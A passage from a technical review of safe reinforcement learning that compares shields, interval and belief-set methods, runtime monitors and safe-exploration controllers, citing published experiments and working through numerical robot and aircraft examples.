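In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built a shield on lists of the states the agent might be in, which they call belief supports. The agent updates its list with a set-membership filter, so the designer has to know which transitions and readings are possible, but not their probabilities. If the goal is just to avoid harm, the model may also include transitions that never actually happen.

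Before the agent starts, an algorithm finds the winning lists of states. A list is winning if a single course of action is safe no matter which state on the list is the true one. The shield then permits an action only if every list that could result from it is also winning.

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six simulated grid tasks. Over 5,000 training episodes, an agent without a shield broke its safety requirement 3,153 times on average, and a shielded agent never did. The proof guarantees zero violations here because the shield's model matched the simulator. The shield also sped up learning on several tasks. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with one. When the researchers switched the shield off gradually during training, the agent broke its safety requirement 27 times, compared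 with 1,867 when they switched it off suddenly.

The main obstacle is the number of lists, which can reach 2ⁿ − 1 for a model with n states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, and an action is allowed only if every part's shield allows it. For a maze with 401 states, the computation of a single shield for the whole model had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while the divided version took 1,605 seconds.

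The largest model with a whole shield had 10,368 states. The largest model with a divided shield whose states were counted had 49,235, less than five times as many, although the paper reports handling environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. During learning, 75% of runs succeeded with the divided shield, compared with 90% with the whole one. Neither shield allowed any violations, and after learning both succeeded in 95% of runs.

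### Intervals from labelled data

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses sets of beliefs for agents whose dynamics are known but whose perception is a neural network. Engineers run the network on images whose true state they know. If k of the n images from state s give reading o, the estimated probability Z(o | s) of that reading is k/n, and the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval around it. For 90 out of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.95. For 0 out of 100, it runs from 0 to 0.036, so the agent does not treat a reading as impossible just because it never occurred in the sample.

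The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. There are 256 intervals, one for each combination of 16 states and 16 readings, so for 95% confidence overall, each may fail with a probability of only about 0.0002. This raises the upper limit on the probability of a reading that never occurred in 100 images from 0.036 to 0.088.

These intervals have an advantage over conformal sets when the policy changes. A new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, which can break the exchangeability that conformal sets rely on, but it does not change the distribution of the network's outputs for images from a given state. The intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for conditions missing from those images, such as fog. Collecting more images in clear weather would narrow the intervals without making the agent any better prepared for fog.

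### Propagating the set of beliefs

Suppose the robot is either far from the wall or near it, and moving forward is safe only if it is far. It stands still, and its belief that it is far lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network can report "far" or "near". In Scarbro and Mangal's two-state example, which fits this situation, the intervals are:

| True state | Probability of "far" | Probability of "near" |
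|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Near | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two probabilities in each row must add up to 1, which narrows the chance of "far" to between 0.7 and 0.9 in the far state and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the near state. If the network reports "far", the new belief is

b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the chances of that report in the far and near states. The belief is lowest when b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4, which gives 0.28/0.52, or about 0.538. It is highest when b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2, which gives 0.54/0.62, or about 0.871.

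With a threshold of 0.6, the belief-set shield blocks the forward move because the robot's chance of being far could be as low as 0.538. A single-belief shield permits the move because the chance calculated from the middle of each range is 0.727. A shield based on a list of states blocks the move however many times the network reports "far", because "near" always remains possible. The belief set does respond to repeated evidence, and its lower limit passes 0.95 after six reports of "far" in a row, compared with four for the single belief.

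The update also implicitly assumes that the network's errors are independent given the state. If glare on the lens makes the network misread a near wall for several seconds, six reports of "far" are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, so the lower limit of 0.95 is wrong.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable, because its corners multiply at each step. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a box that records the lowest and highest probability of each state. They find each limit with a linear program, after removing two obstacles. The first is that the update multiplies two unknowns, the predicted probability y and the reading's probability w. They replace each product with linear inequalities that every real product satisfies. For example, if y is at least 0.4 and w is at least 0.7, then (y − 0.4)(w − 0.7) cannot be negative, so

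yw ≥ 0.7y + 0.4w − 0.28.

The second obstacle is the division in Bayes' rule, which can be removed without approximation by rescaling all the variables. One more linear program then finds the lowest value of φ(a, b) in the box, and the shield permits action a if that value is at least β.

The box always contains the exact set, so the test is sound, but it can block actions unnecessarily. Scarbro and Mangal compared the box with a large sample of beliefs that really were possible. The lowest safety probability in the box was on average 0.048 below the lowest in the sample. Part of this gap may come from beliefs the sample missed, but it is almost as large as the 0.05 chance of error that a threshold of 0.95 allows.

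### The guarantee and its decay

The shield's starting point is a safe set C of states and, for each state, the actions that would keep the system in C with probability at least γ. A permitted action is one of these with probability at least β, so each step keeps the system in C with probability at least βγ. Over H steps, the probability of staying safe is therefore at least

(βγ)^H.

This holds with confidence λ over the labelled images, where λ is the probability that all the intervals are correct.

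In all of Scarbro and Mangal's tests γ is 1, so only β matters. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 36% over 20 steps and 0.6% over 100. Observed safety was better, with 66% of runs on their aircraft task avoiding failure for 20 steps with the same β. A designer who needs a guarantee of 95% over 20 steps has to raise β to 0.9974. In the two-state example, the robot would then need twelve consecutive reports of "far" before it could move, instead of six.

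### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal trained a neural controller without a shield for each of four simulated tasks, then added different shields. When a shield blocked the controller's action, it substituted a random permitted one. They ran 200 trials per condition. They counted a trial as failed if it reached an unsafe state, as stuck if the shield blocked every action, and as safe otherwise.

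In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to stay near the centre line of a runway, using a camera. The model has 16 states and 16 readings. Obstacle is a maze with 50 states and only three readings, so the agent has to work out its position from its history. The table gives results for "uniform" perception, in which each run draws its perception probabilities at random from within the intervals:

| Task | Shield | β | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
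|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Belief set | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Belief set | 0.95 | 34% | 26.5% | 39.5% |
| TaxiNet | List of states | – | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 0.95 | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | Belief set | 0.95 | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
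| Obstacle | List of states | – | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The list-based shield was nearly useless on both tasks. On TaxiNet there was no winning list, so the shield's guarantee did not apply.

For their main TaxiNet comparison, Scarbro and Mangal used the threshold that gave each shield the fewest failures. The belief-set shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, against 35.5% and 15.5% for the single-belief shield. With 200 runs each, chance alone would produce a difference in failures this large about 3% of the time. But picking the best of nine thresholds favours lucky results, and the two shields used different thresholds. When both used 0.95, their failure rates differed by 1.5 points, well within sampling error.

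They also tested "adversarial" perception, for which an optimiser searched the intervals for probabilities that made the agent fail. The failure rates for the belief set and the single belief were 33.5% and 38.5% at a threshold of 0.90, and 27% and 37.5% at 0.95. Averaged over both thresholds and both kinds of perception, the belief set failed in 30% of runs and the single belief in 37%. That difference is too large to be mere sampling error, though smaller than the headline 10 points. (The adversary was fairly weak, as it scored each candidate on only five runs. At a threshold of 0.95, the belief set failed less often against it than under uniform perception.)

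The evidence from Obstacle is stronger because both shields used the same threshold and the gap between 5.5% and 16% is well beyond sampling error. Under adversarial perception, the gap narrows to 7.5% versus 12%, which is not well beyond sampling error.

The belief set was impractical on the two larger tasks. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 states and 82 readings. A single reading nearly identifies the state, and every shield that could run failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck. In Refuel, which has 344 states, a vehicle crosses a grid with limited fuel, and the variables that indicate danger are hidden. A single-belief shield never failed on this task but got stuck in 84% of runs. A much simpler shield that used only the latest reading, with a threshold of 0.50, completed 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%.

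This limit is due to speed. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds with the belief set and about 0.01 milliseconds with a single belief. Scarbro and Mangal also tried tracking 500 sampled beliefs instead of a box, which took 21 milliseconds and ran on all four tasks. This sampled version's lowest failure rate on TaxiNet was 26.5%, close to the belief set's, but it is not sound because the sample can miss the worst belief.

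### Why a stuck agent is a cost

A shield that blocks every action prevents unsafe choices but also stops the agent from doing anything useful, so failure rates on their own are a poor measure of a shield's quality. They also don't cover what happens after the agent gets stuck, because the simulation ends there. A real aircraft with no permitted steering command would still be rolling along the runway.

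On TaxiNet with a threshold of 0.90 and uniform perception, the shield using a belief set failed 10.5 percentage points less often than the one using a single belief, but got stuck 20.5 points more often. The belief set is therefore the better choice only if a stuck run does less than about half the harm of a failed one. That may be true for a warehouse robot that can stop and wait for help, but it is probably false for an aircraft in the air.

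Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe a trade-off between two kinds of shield. Some shields compare each action with the safest one available, so they always permit something, but they cannot limit the overall risk because even the safest action may be very dangerous. Shields with a fixed risk threshold do limit it, but sometimes no action passes. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the risk from each permitted action is at most λ′, the probability of harm within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ′)ⁿ, provided that the agent knows its state and never gets stuck. They suggest measuring before deployment how often no action is left, and returning control to a person when this happens, which only helps if the person has time to react.

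Belief sets can also leave the agent without an acceptable action. The shield checks whether an action would be acceptable in each state if the agent could see that state, but not whether the agent will know enough at the next step to find another acceptable action. The robot in the corridor had the same problem when each of its possible positions had a safe command but no command was safe for all of them. The winning lists account for this, and Carr and colleagues also require that the goal remain reachable, because a shield that only avoids harm can lead the agent into a dead end.

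When a shield restricts an agent's moves, the agent can sometimes escape the restriction by gathering information. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to evade a faster robot that it often cannot see. When the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, the agent scanned the grid, which shortened its list of possible states.

### Comparison with a conformal shield

Scarbro and colleagues build their own shield on conformal prediction. The network returns a conformal set of states for each image, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The shield doesn't use earlier images, and it doesn't distinguish likely states in the set from unlikely ones.

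Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with theirs on a version of TaxiNet that used simulated images, so the results are not comparable with those above. At the settings with the fewest failures, under uniform perception, they found:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Belief set, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

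The paper gives 200 runs per row, but the error margins for the two belief shields match 100 runs. The differences between the conformal shield and the belief set exceed sampling error with either number. The conformal shield failed less often mainly because it stopped almost every run. When its coverage was lowered to 95%, it never got stuck, but 75% of runs failed. The other 25% ended safely, which is about the same share as with the belief set and a smaller share than with the single belief.

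This comparison tests how useful the shields are, but not whether the conformal sets behind their guarantees keep their coverage when a shield changes which states the agent visits.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

An agent may instead see its state perfectly but not know how likely each outcome of an action is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) constructs a shield for this case. It models the system as a robust Markov decision process, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a set, and an imagined adversary picks the worst value.

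Their shield gives the agent a budget, which is the probability of harm still allowed over the rest of the run. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and a shortcut leads to a slippery ledge with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and otherwise to a safe floor. From the ledge, even the most careful behaviour carries a 0.2 risk of a fall. In the worst case, the shortcut uses up 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the budget, so the shield permits it. If the agent ends up on the ledge, its new budget is 0.2 and it has to behave as carefully as possible. If it reaches the floor, its new budget can be 0.0125, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05. If the upper limit for reaching the ledge were 0.3, the shortcut would use up 0.06, and the shield would not let the agent take it with probability 1.

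This avoids two weaknesses of the belief-set shield. The guarantee does not weaken with each step, because the budget covers the whole run. The agent also never gets stuck, because the budget in each state is enough for the most careful behaviour from there. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for all the admissible probabilities. Under further conditions, the shield also permits policies that earn as much reward as any safe policy, or nearly as much. Both results rely on the agent seeing every state that matters for safety.

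The experiments used Clopper–Pearson intervals learned from between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples of each action in each state, with an overall confidence of 95%. Shields built from these intervals met the required safety level on all three groups of tasks. Shields built from simple estimates of the probabilities earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, enough to reveal large violations but not small ones.

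When samples were very scarce, the intervals were so wide that no shield could be built, because even the most careful behaviour might exceed the budget. Rare events are also a problem because no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume that each possible one has at least some minimum probability.

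### Monitors that raise an alarm

A monitor is a less intrusive option that estimates the risk and raises an alarm but leaves the agent's actions alone. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn an interval hidden Markov model, which describes a system's hidden states and readings but has no actions to choose. The model gives each transition probability as an interval. From the readings so far, the monitor calculates the highest probability of harm within a set number of steps, across all models whose transition probabilities lie within those intervals.

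In a small example, a system moves from a known starting state to an unsafe state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to a safe state that produces the same reading. After that reading, a monitor that uses the whole interval reports the worst-case risk, 0.3, while a monitor that uses a single estimate of 0.2 reports 0.2. With an alarm threshold of 0.25, only the interval monitor would raise the alarm. Skurka and colleagues show that the time needed to find the worst case grows only polynomially with the length of the history.

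The interval monitor and a monitor with single estimates were both compared with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. In a simulation of two robots, one watching the other, the monitor with single estimates put the risk too low for almost half of the test histories, though usually by little. The interval monitor almost never did. As a result, averaged over all alarm thresholds, it missed fewer dangerous cases (70.6%, compared with 76.1% for single estimates) but raised false alarms in more of the safe ones (21.4%, compared with 17.1%). The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds near 1, at which hardly anything triggers an alarm. In another test, where the system rarely entered some regions, the monitor with single estimates sometimes rated a high risk as low.

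The interval monitor is certain to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie within its intervals. Skurka and colleagues prove that their intervals converge to the true values as data accumulate, but unlike Clopper–Pearson intervals, theirs come with no confidence level for a finite amount of data. When they left some variables out of the model of a board game, the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On a robot model with about 2,000 states, it took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds when using single probability values instead of intervals. On their largest models, with more than 10,000 states, learning either reached a 12-hour limit or produced risk estimates far from the ideal monitor's.

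## Safe exploration

A shield permits more actions when its model set is small, but the set shrinks only when the agent acts. When an agent learns while it works, each action must be safe for every model the agent has not yet ruled out, and its result determines which actions the shield permits next.

### The loop between learning and permission

The robot is again in front of a wall at 3.0. Its position is in [1.8, 2.1], and disturbances are at most 0.1. At first the agent knows only that its gain is between 0.5 and 1.5. In the worst case, a command u moves the robot to 2.1 + 1.5u + 0.1, so the largest safe command is about 0.53. Once the agent knows that the gain is at most 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.89.

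The agent also learns less about the gain from cautious commands. Even when it measures its position exactly, a command u confines the gain to an interval of width 0.2/u. That width is 0.22 for a command of 0.89 and 0.375 for a command of 0.53. For a command of 0.1 it is 2.0, twice the range the agent started with.

Suppose the true gain is 0.87 and someone carries the robot back to exactly 2.1 before each trial. The agent always uses the largest safe command, and by chance no disturbance occurs:

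| Trial | Range of possible gains beforehand | Largest safe command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.68 to 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.80 |

Further trials of this kind raise the limit only to 0.805, although an agent that knew the gain exactly could command 0.92. The limit stays lower because the agent has to allow for the disturbance both when it interprets the last move and when it predicts the next. If a command of 0.80 instead met an actual disturbance of −0.08, the highest possible gain would drop to about 0.895 and the limit would rise to 0.89.

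### When no safe action is informative

The loop can also stall at the start. From a position of exactly 2.75, the largest safe forward command is 0.1 when the gain could be 1.5. If disturbances on this floor never exceed 0.02, every such move is also consistent with a gain of 1.5, so the agent can repeat the command forever without lowering its upper limit on the gain. In this example, the robot can avoid the stall by backing away from the wall, because its gain is the same on the open floor and the agent learns as much from a command of −1 as from a command of 1.

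Safe exploration can't reduce uncertainty about a quantity that matters only in the dangerous region. Suppose the floor is wet from 2.8 up to the wall, and a robot that enters the wet strip slides between 0.1 and 0.6 further. In the worst case it hits the wall, so the shield never lets it enter. Driving on the dry floor gives no information about the slide, so the robot will keep avoiding the strip even if the true slide is 0.1 and entering would be safe. Someone has to test the robot on a wet floor elsewhere, or find a physical argument for a smaller upper limit on the slide.

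### Robust adaptive model predictive control

The most developed form of the loop comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several commands ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. The robust adaptive version repeats four steps:

1. It updates the model set with the latest transition.
2. It plans a sequence of commands and a tube, which here means a sequence of sets that contain the state under every model in the set and every admissible disturbance. The tube has to stay within the safety limits and end in a region where the system can remain.
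3. It adds a small, bounded random variation to the first command and carries it out.
4. It measures the new state and starts again.

With fixed commands, the tube soon becomes too wide, as it did for the robot's plan of four commands of 0.2. Even if the robot started from a known position of 1.95, with a gain between 0.85 and 0.90, the tube for that plan would be 0.84 wide and reach past the wall. Tube methods therefore plan with a feedback rule. If the robot subtracts from each command how far it has overshot its planned position, the errors no longer accumulate. The tube is then 0.25 wide after four steps, and the highest possible position is 2.77.

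A smaller model set narrows the tube further. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) describes this effect and presents a method that also learns the conditions the end of the tube must meet.

### Why the plan stays feasible

As with a shield's fallback, a plan that the agent has already verified stays valid when the model set shrinks. Köhler, Kötting and colleagues (2019), in *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems*, use this to prove that the agent never runs out of safe plans if two conditions hold. Let Φ(X, u, Θ) be a set that contains every state the system could reach from the set X with command u, under any model in Θ and any admissible disturbance. A safe plan consists of commands u(0), …, u(N) and sets X(0), …, X(N) such that:

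- X(0) contains the present state
- X(k+1) contains Φ(X(k), u(k), Θ) for every k below N
- every X(k) and u(k) respects the safety limits
- X(N) contains Φ(X(N), u(N), Θ), so repeating the last command keeps the system in the last set

One step later, the agent can reuse this plan by dropping the first command and repeating the last one. The real state lies in X(1), because the tube allowed for the true model and the actual disturbance. If the model set has since shrunk, each Φ is no larger than before and still fits inside the next set of the old plan. So if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

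The first condition is that the model set always contains the true model and never grows. The second is that Φ never grows when its inputs shrink. Approximating the model set can break the first condition. Suppose the agent encloses its model set in a disk, and new data rule out all but a thin slice at the disk's edge. A smaller disk can enclose the slice, but it extends beyond the old disk, so it contains models that the old plan did not allow for. Köhler and colleagues avoid this by using boxes that always lie inside their predecessors.

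An agent can also use what it has learned to improve the feedback rule itself. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) does this by recomputing both the rule and the shape of the tube. The old plan then does not carry over to the new problem, and according to the paper, there is no guarantee in advance that the new problem has a solution, so the algorithm includes a backup branch.

### Paying for information

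The random variation in step 3 provides persistent excitation, and the safety limits keep states and commands bounded, so the data meet the conditions of the convergence theorem by Li and colleagues. The robot must leave room for this variation within the safety limits. If it varies its commands by up to 0.05, the largest command it can plan falls from 0.89 to 0.84.

Lu and colleagues have the planner look for informative commands instead. For each plan, they calculate β, which measures how strongly the planned states and commands would excite the least excited direction. They then subtract γβ from the objective that the planner minimises, where γ sets how much tracking performance the designer will give up for information. They could also require a fixed minimum β, but in their simulations a low minimum made learning slow, and a high one often left the planner with no solution, so it had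 to plan again without the requirement. Rewarding β can't cause this problem, because it leaves the safety constraints unchanged.

They tested the method on a system with two state variables and three unknown parameters. In a run that put a heavy weight on information, the volume of the model set changed as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
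| Volume of the model set | 100% | 30% | 18.5% | 12.8% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 0.25% |

At 0.25% of its original volume, a three-dimensional box still has sides about 14% of their original length on average. The region in which the plan may end grew as the set shrank, so the simulation shows learning expanding what the agent is permitted to do. No run violated a constraint, as the proof guarantees.

In a separate comparison, the benefit from seeking information was modest. After 100 steps, the model set had 18.3% of its original volume without an incentive, 18.5% with a fixed minimum β and 16.6% with the reward. These figures come from a single sequence of disturbances, which was the same for all the methods. Lu and colleagues' proof that the state settles down also requires the designer to switch the reward off eventually, because continued experimentation disturbs the state.

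### The tracking experiment

Li and colleagues used such a controller in their tracking simulation, where set-membership estimation did better than least-squares regions. The system is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.9u(t) + w(t),

with disturbances drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The controller knew at first only that the first coefficient lay between 1.0 and 1.2 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. It had to follow the target 8 sin(t/20) while keeping both x and u between −10 and 10, and it added random variations of up to 0.01 to its commands.

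Li and colleagues plot the tracking but give no figures for the cost, so the size of set membership's advantage is hard to judge. They also shrank the 90% least-squares region to make the difference between the curves easier to see, taking the minimum of the usual formula and the dominant factors of another. The smaller region improved the least-squares controller's performance, but a region based on only the dominant factors may no longer have 90% confidence.

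Tracking the moving target provided most of the exploration in this experiment. It requires a command of roughly −0.22x plus a term that varies by up to 0.44 in either direction. That term makes it possible to tell the two coefficients apart, and it is over 40 times as large as the added noise. A controller that had to hold x constant would get much less information from its task and depend far more on the noise.

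### Exploration with Gaussian processes

Machine-learning researchers built a similar loop for unknown functions, using confidence sets instead of guaranteed ones. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) models the dynamics with a Gaussian process. The agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region.

To certify a larger region, the method uses a Lyapunov function v, which assigns a number to each state. If v decreases at every step from every state where v is at most c, a system that starts in that region never leaves it. The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it requires v to decrease for all next states in the confidence set. It then tries actions inside the certified region where the model's predictions are most uncertain. The new data shrink the confidence sets, so the condition may hold for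 a larger c.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region lies inside the true one and the experiments never take the system out of it. The agent eventually finds the largest region it can certify with the given v, up to a chosen accuracy. Random sensor noise may be unbounded as long as its tails are light enough. The designer must supply a limit on how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics is, measured in the Gaussian process's associated norm. This limit is as hard to justify from data as a Lipschitz constant.

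Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues followed in 2018 with *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, which uses a Gaussian process to predict several steps ahead and correct unsafe actions. A year later, Köhler and colleagues observed that controllers with learned models of this kind did well in some experiments, but that the robust control theory needed to guarantee their safety was still immature compared with set-membership methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) cites both Gaussian-process papers as evidence that such methods are often limited to systems with few variables, and uses neural networks instead.

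### Certification by an ensemble of networks

Gronauer and colleagues train five small networks to predict the next state, each with its own spread. When the learning agent proposes an action, a planner uses each network to compute a tube of ellipsoids. It looks for the action closest to the proposed one for which all five tubes stay within the limits and end in a terminal set, a region the agent already considers safe. If it finds none, the agent follows its last successful plan.

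The terminal set controls how fast the agent explores, because the agent may go only where it can return to this set within a few steps. During training, the set grows to cover the states from which the planner found a solution, with a delay of up to 20 rounds. In tests on a pendulum, longer delays led to fewer violations but lower rewards.

They compared the method with five others on four simulated tasks, whose states had between 2 and 12 variables. It generally had far fewer violations than the others, but its final reward was slightly lower than the best of theirs. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about another factor of ten. The method then had no violations on the pendulum and almost none on a drone. The paper plots the violation totals on a logarithmic scale without listing them. Two of the competing methods needed initial data that included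 violations, while this one learned from 8,000 steps of a safe controller, which would take under three minutes on a real robot at 50 steps per second.

Balancing a pole on a cart was harder. The pole starts upright, where a small error grows quickly, and a larger terminal set soon includes states from which the controller cannot yet recover. Gronauer and colleagues say that gathering the data for an accurate model around such unstable regions is still an unsolved problem.

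The paper's safety argument is the familiar induction with a fallback plan, but it assumes that the networks' tubes contain the real trajectory, which nothing in the training ensures. The ellipsoid for the first predicted step, as printed, extends only one standard deviation from the mean. With two state variables, it would contain 39% of outcomes even if the network's predicted normal distribution were exactly right. Five networks together cover more, but the paper doesn't give the probability that they contain the outcome.

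The argument also requires the terminal set to lie inside the region that the backup controller can keep safe. The algorithm builds the terminal set by drawing the smallest convex shape around all the states where planning succeeded, which can include untested states. The planner failed in up to 2% of time steps on most tasks, and in about 39% in the worst case, on a robot arm. After several failures in a row, the algorithm replaces the hard limits with penalties, and the guarantee no longer holds.

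Speed is another limit. Gronauer and colleagues report that, on the pendulum, one decision with five networks of 20 neurons per layer took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, while their simulated drone received a new reading every 0.02 seconds. With 100 neurons per layer, a decision took 26 seconds.

### Exploring to learn faster

An agent can also use a model set to decide which actions are worth trying. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models* (van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes, 2025) uses the set to calculate lower and upper bounds on each action's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then behaves as well as possible. The upper bound assumes the most favourable model in the set at every step, and the lower bound assumes the least favourable.

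Suppose the value of going left lies between 2 and 7, of going right between 4 and 5, and of going back between 1 and 3. Going back can never be best, since going right is worth at least 4, so the agent need not try it. For the other two, van Hulst and colleagues suggest a weight based on how far the value might exceed 4:

weight = (upper − 4)² / (2(upper − lower))

This gives 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, so when the agent explores, it goes left 64% of the time.

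They tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid world with slippery ice. The agent knew the map and which moves were possible, but not how likely it was to slip. It found the best policy much sooner, and more consistently over 100 runs, than an agent that explored at random. The agent also learned faster on a cart-pole system whose dynamics it knew except for one mass.

Faster learning is a different aim from safety. In the example, the agent prefers the action with the lower worst case because that action has the highest best case. In Frozen Lake, reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Falling through the ice therefore earns the same reward as running out of time, and the agent avoids holes only because they do not lead to the goal.

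The bounds also lose their guarantee when the agent updates them. The algorithm penalizes models that differ from the observed frequencies, rather than discarding models that contradict the data. Van Hulst and colleagues note that the resulting bounds are certain to contain the true value only without this penalty or in the limit of infinite data.

A designer could combine the two aims by using a shield to remove unsafe actions and value bounds to choose among the rest. But the proof that the agent finds the best policy assumes that it visits every state infinitely often, and the shield would prevent some of those visits. At most, one could hope that the agent finds the best policy among those the shield permits.

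### What the agent needs at the start

None of the safe methods can begin from nothing. They differ in what the designer has to supply before the first action:

| Method | Starting knowledge |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | a parameter range that contains the truth, a disturbance bound, and one feedback rule that stabilises every model in the range |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | a safe initial policy, a limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and a limit on the scale of the noise |
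| Gronauer and colleagues | a backup controller, the region it keeps safe, and networks accurate enough to capture the real motion |

Each method assumes an initial safe region, a fallback and valid bounds. Exploration can enlarge the region and tighten the bounds, but it cannot correct bounds that were wrong from the start. The agent may discover the error only by violating a safety constraint.

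Making the initial range very wide does not solve the problem either. If the motor might be wired backwards, the gain could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. Then no command reliably moves the robot away from the wall, and no single feedback rule works for every model in the range.

Gronauer and colleagues argue that a backup controller is easy to design in a few rounds of trial and error, because it only has to keep the system in a small region. This is reasonable for a pendulum, because random commands cannot swing it beyond its limits. For other systems, those first trials are unsafe exploration and need a separate safeguard.

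A robot in the middle of an empty hall can safely find out which way its motor turns without any model. Selim and colleagues collected the data for their shield from random commands in an empty space. A power grid has no comparable place to experiment, so its designers have to get the first bounds and the first fallback from physics, records of past operation or a simulator.
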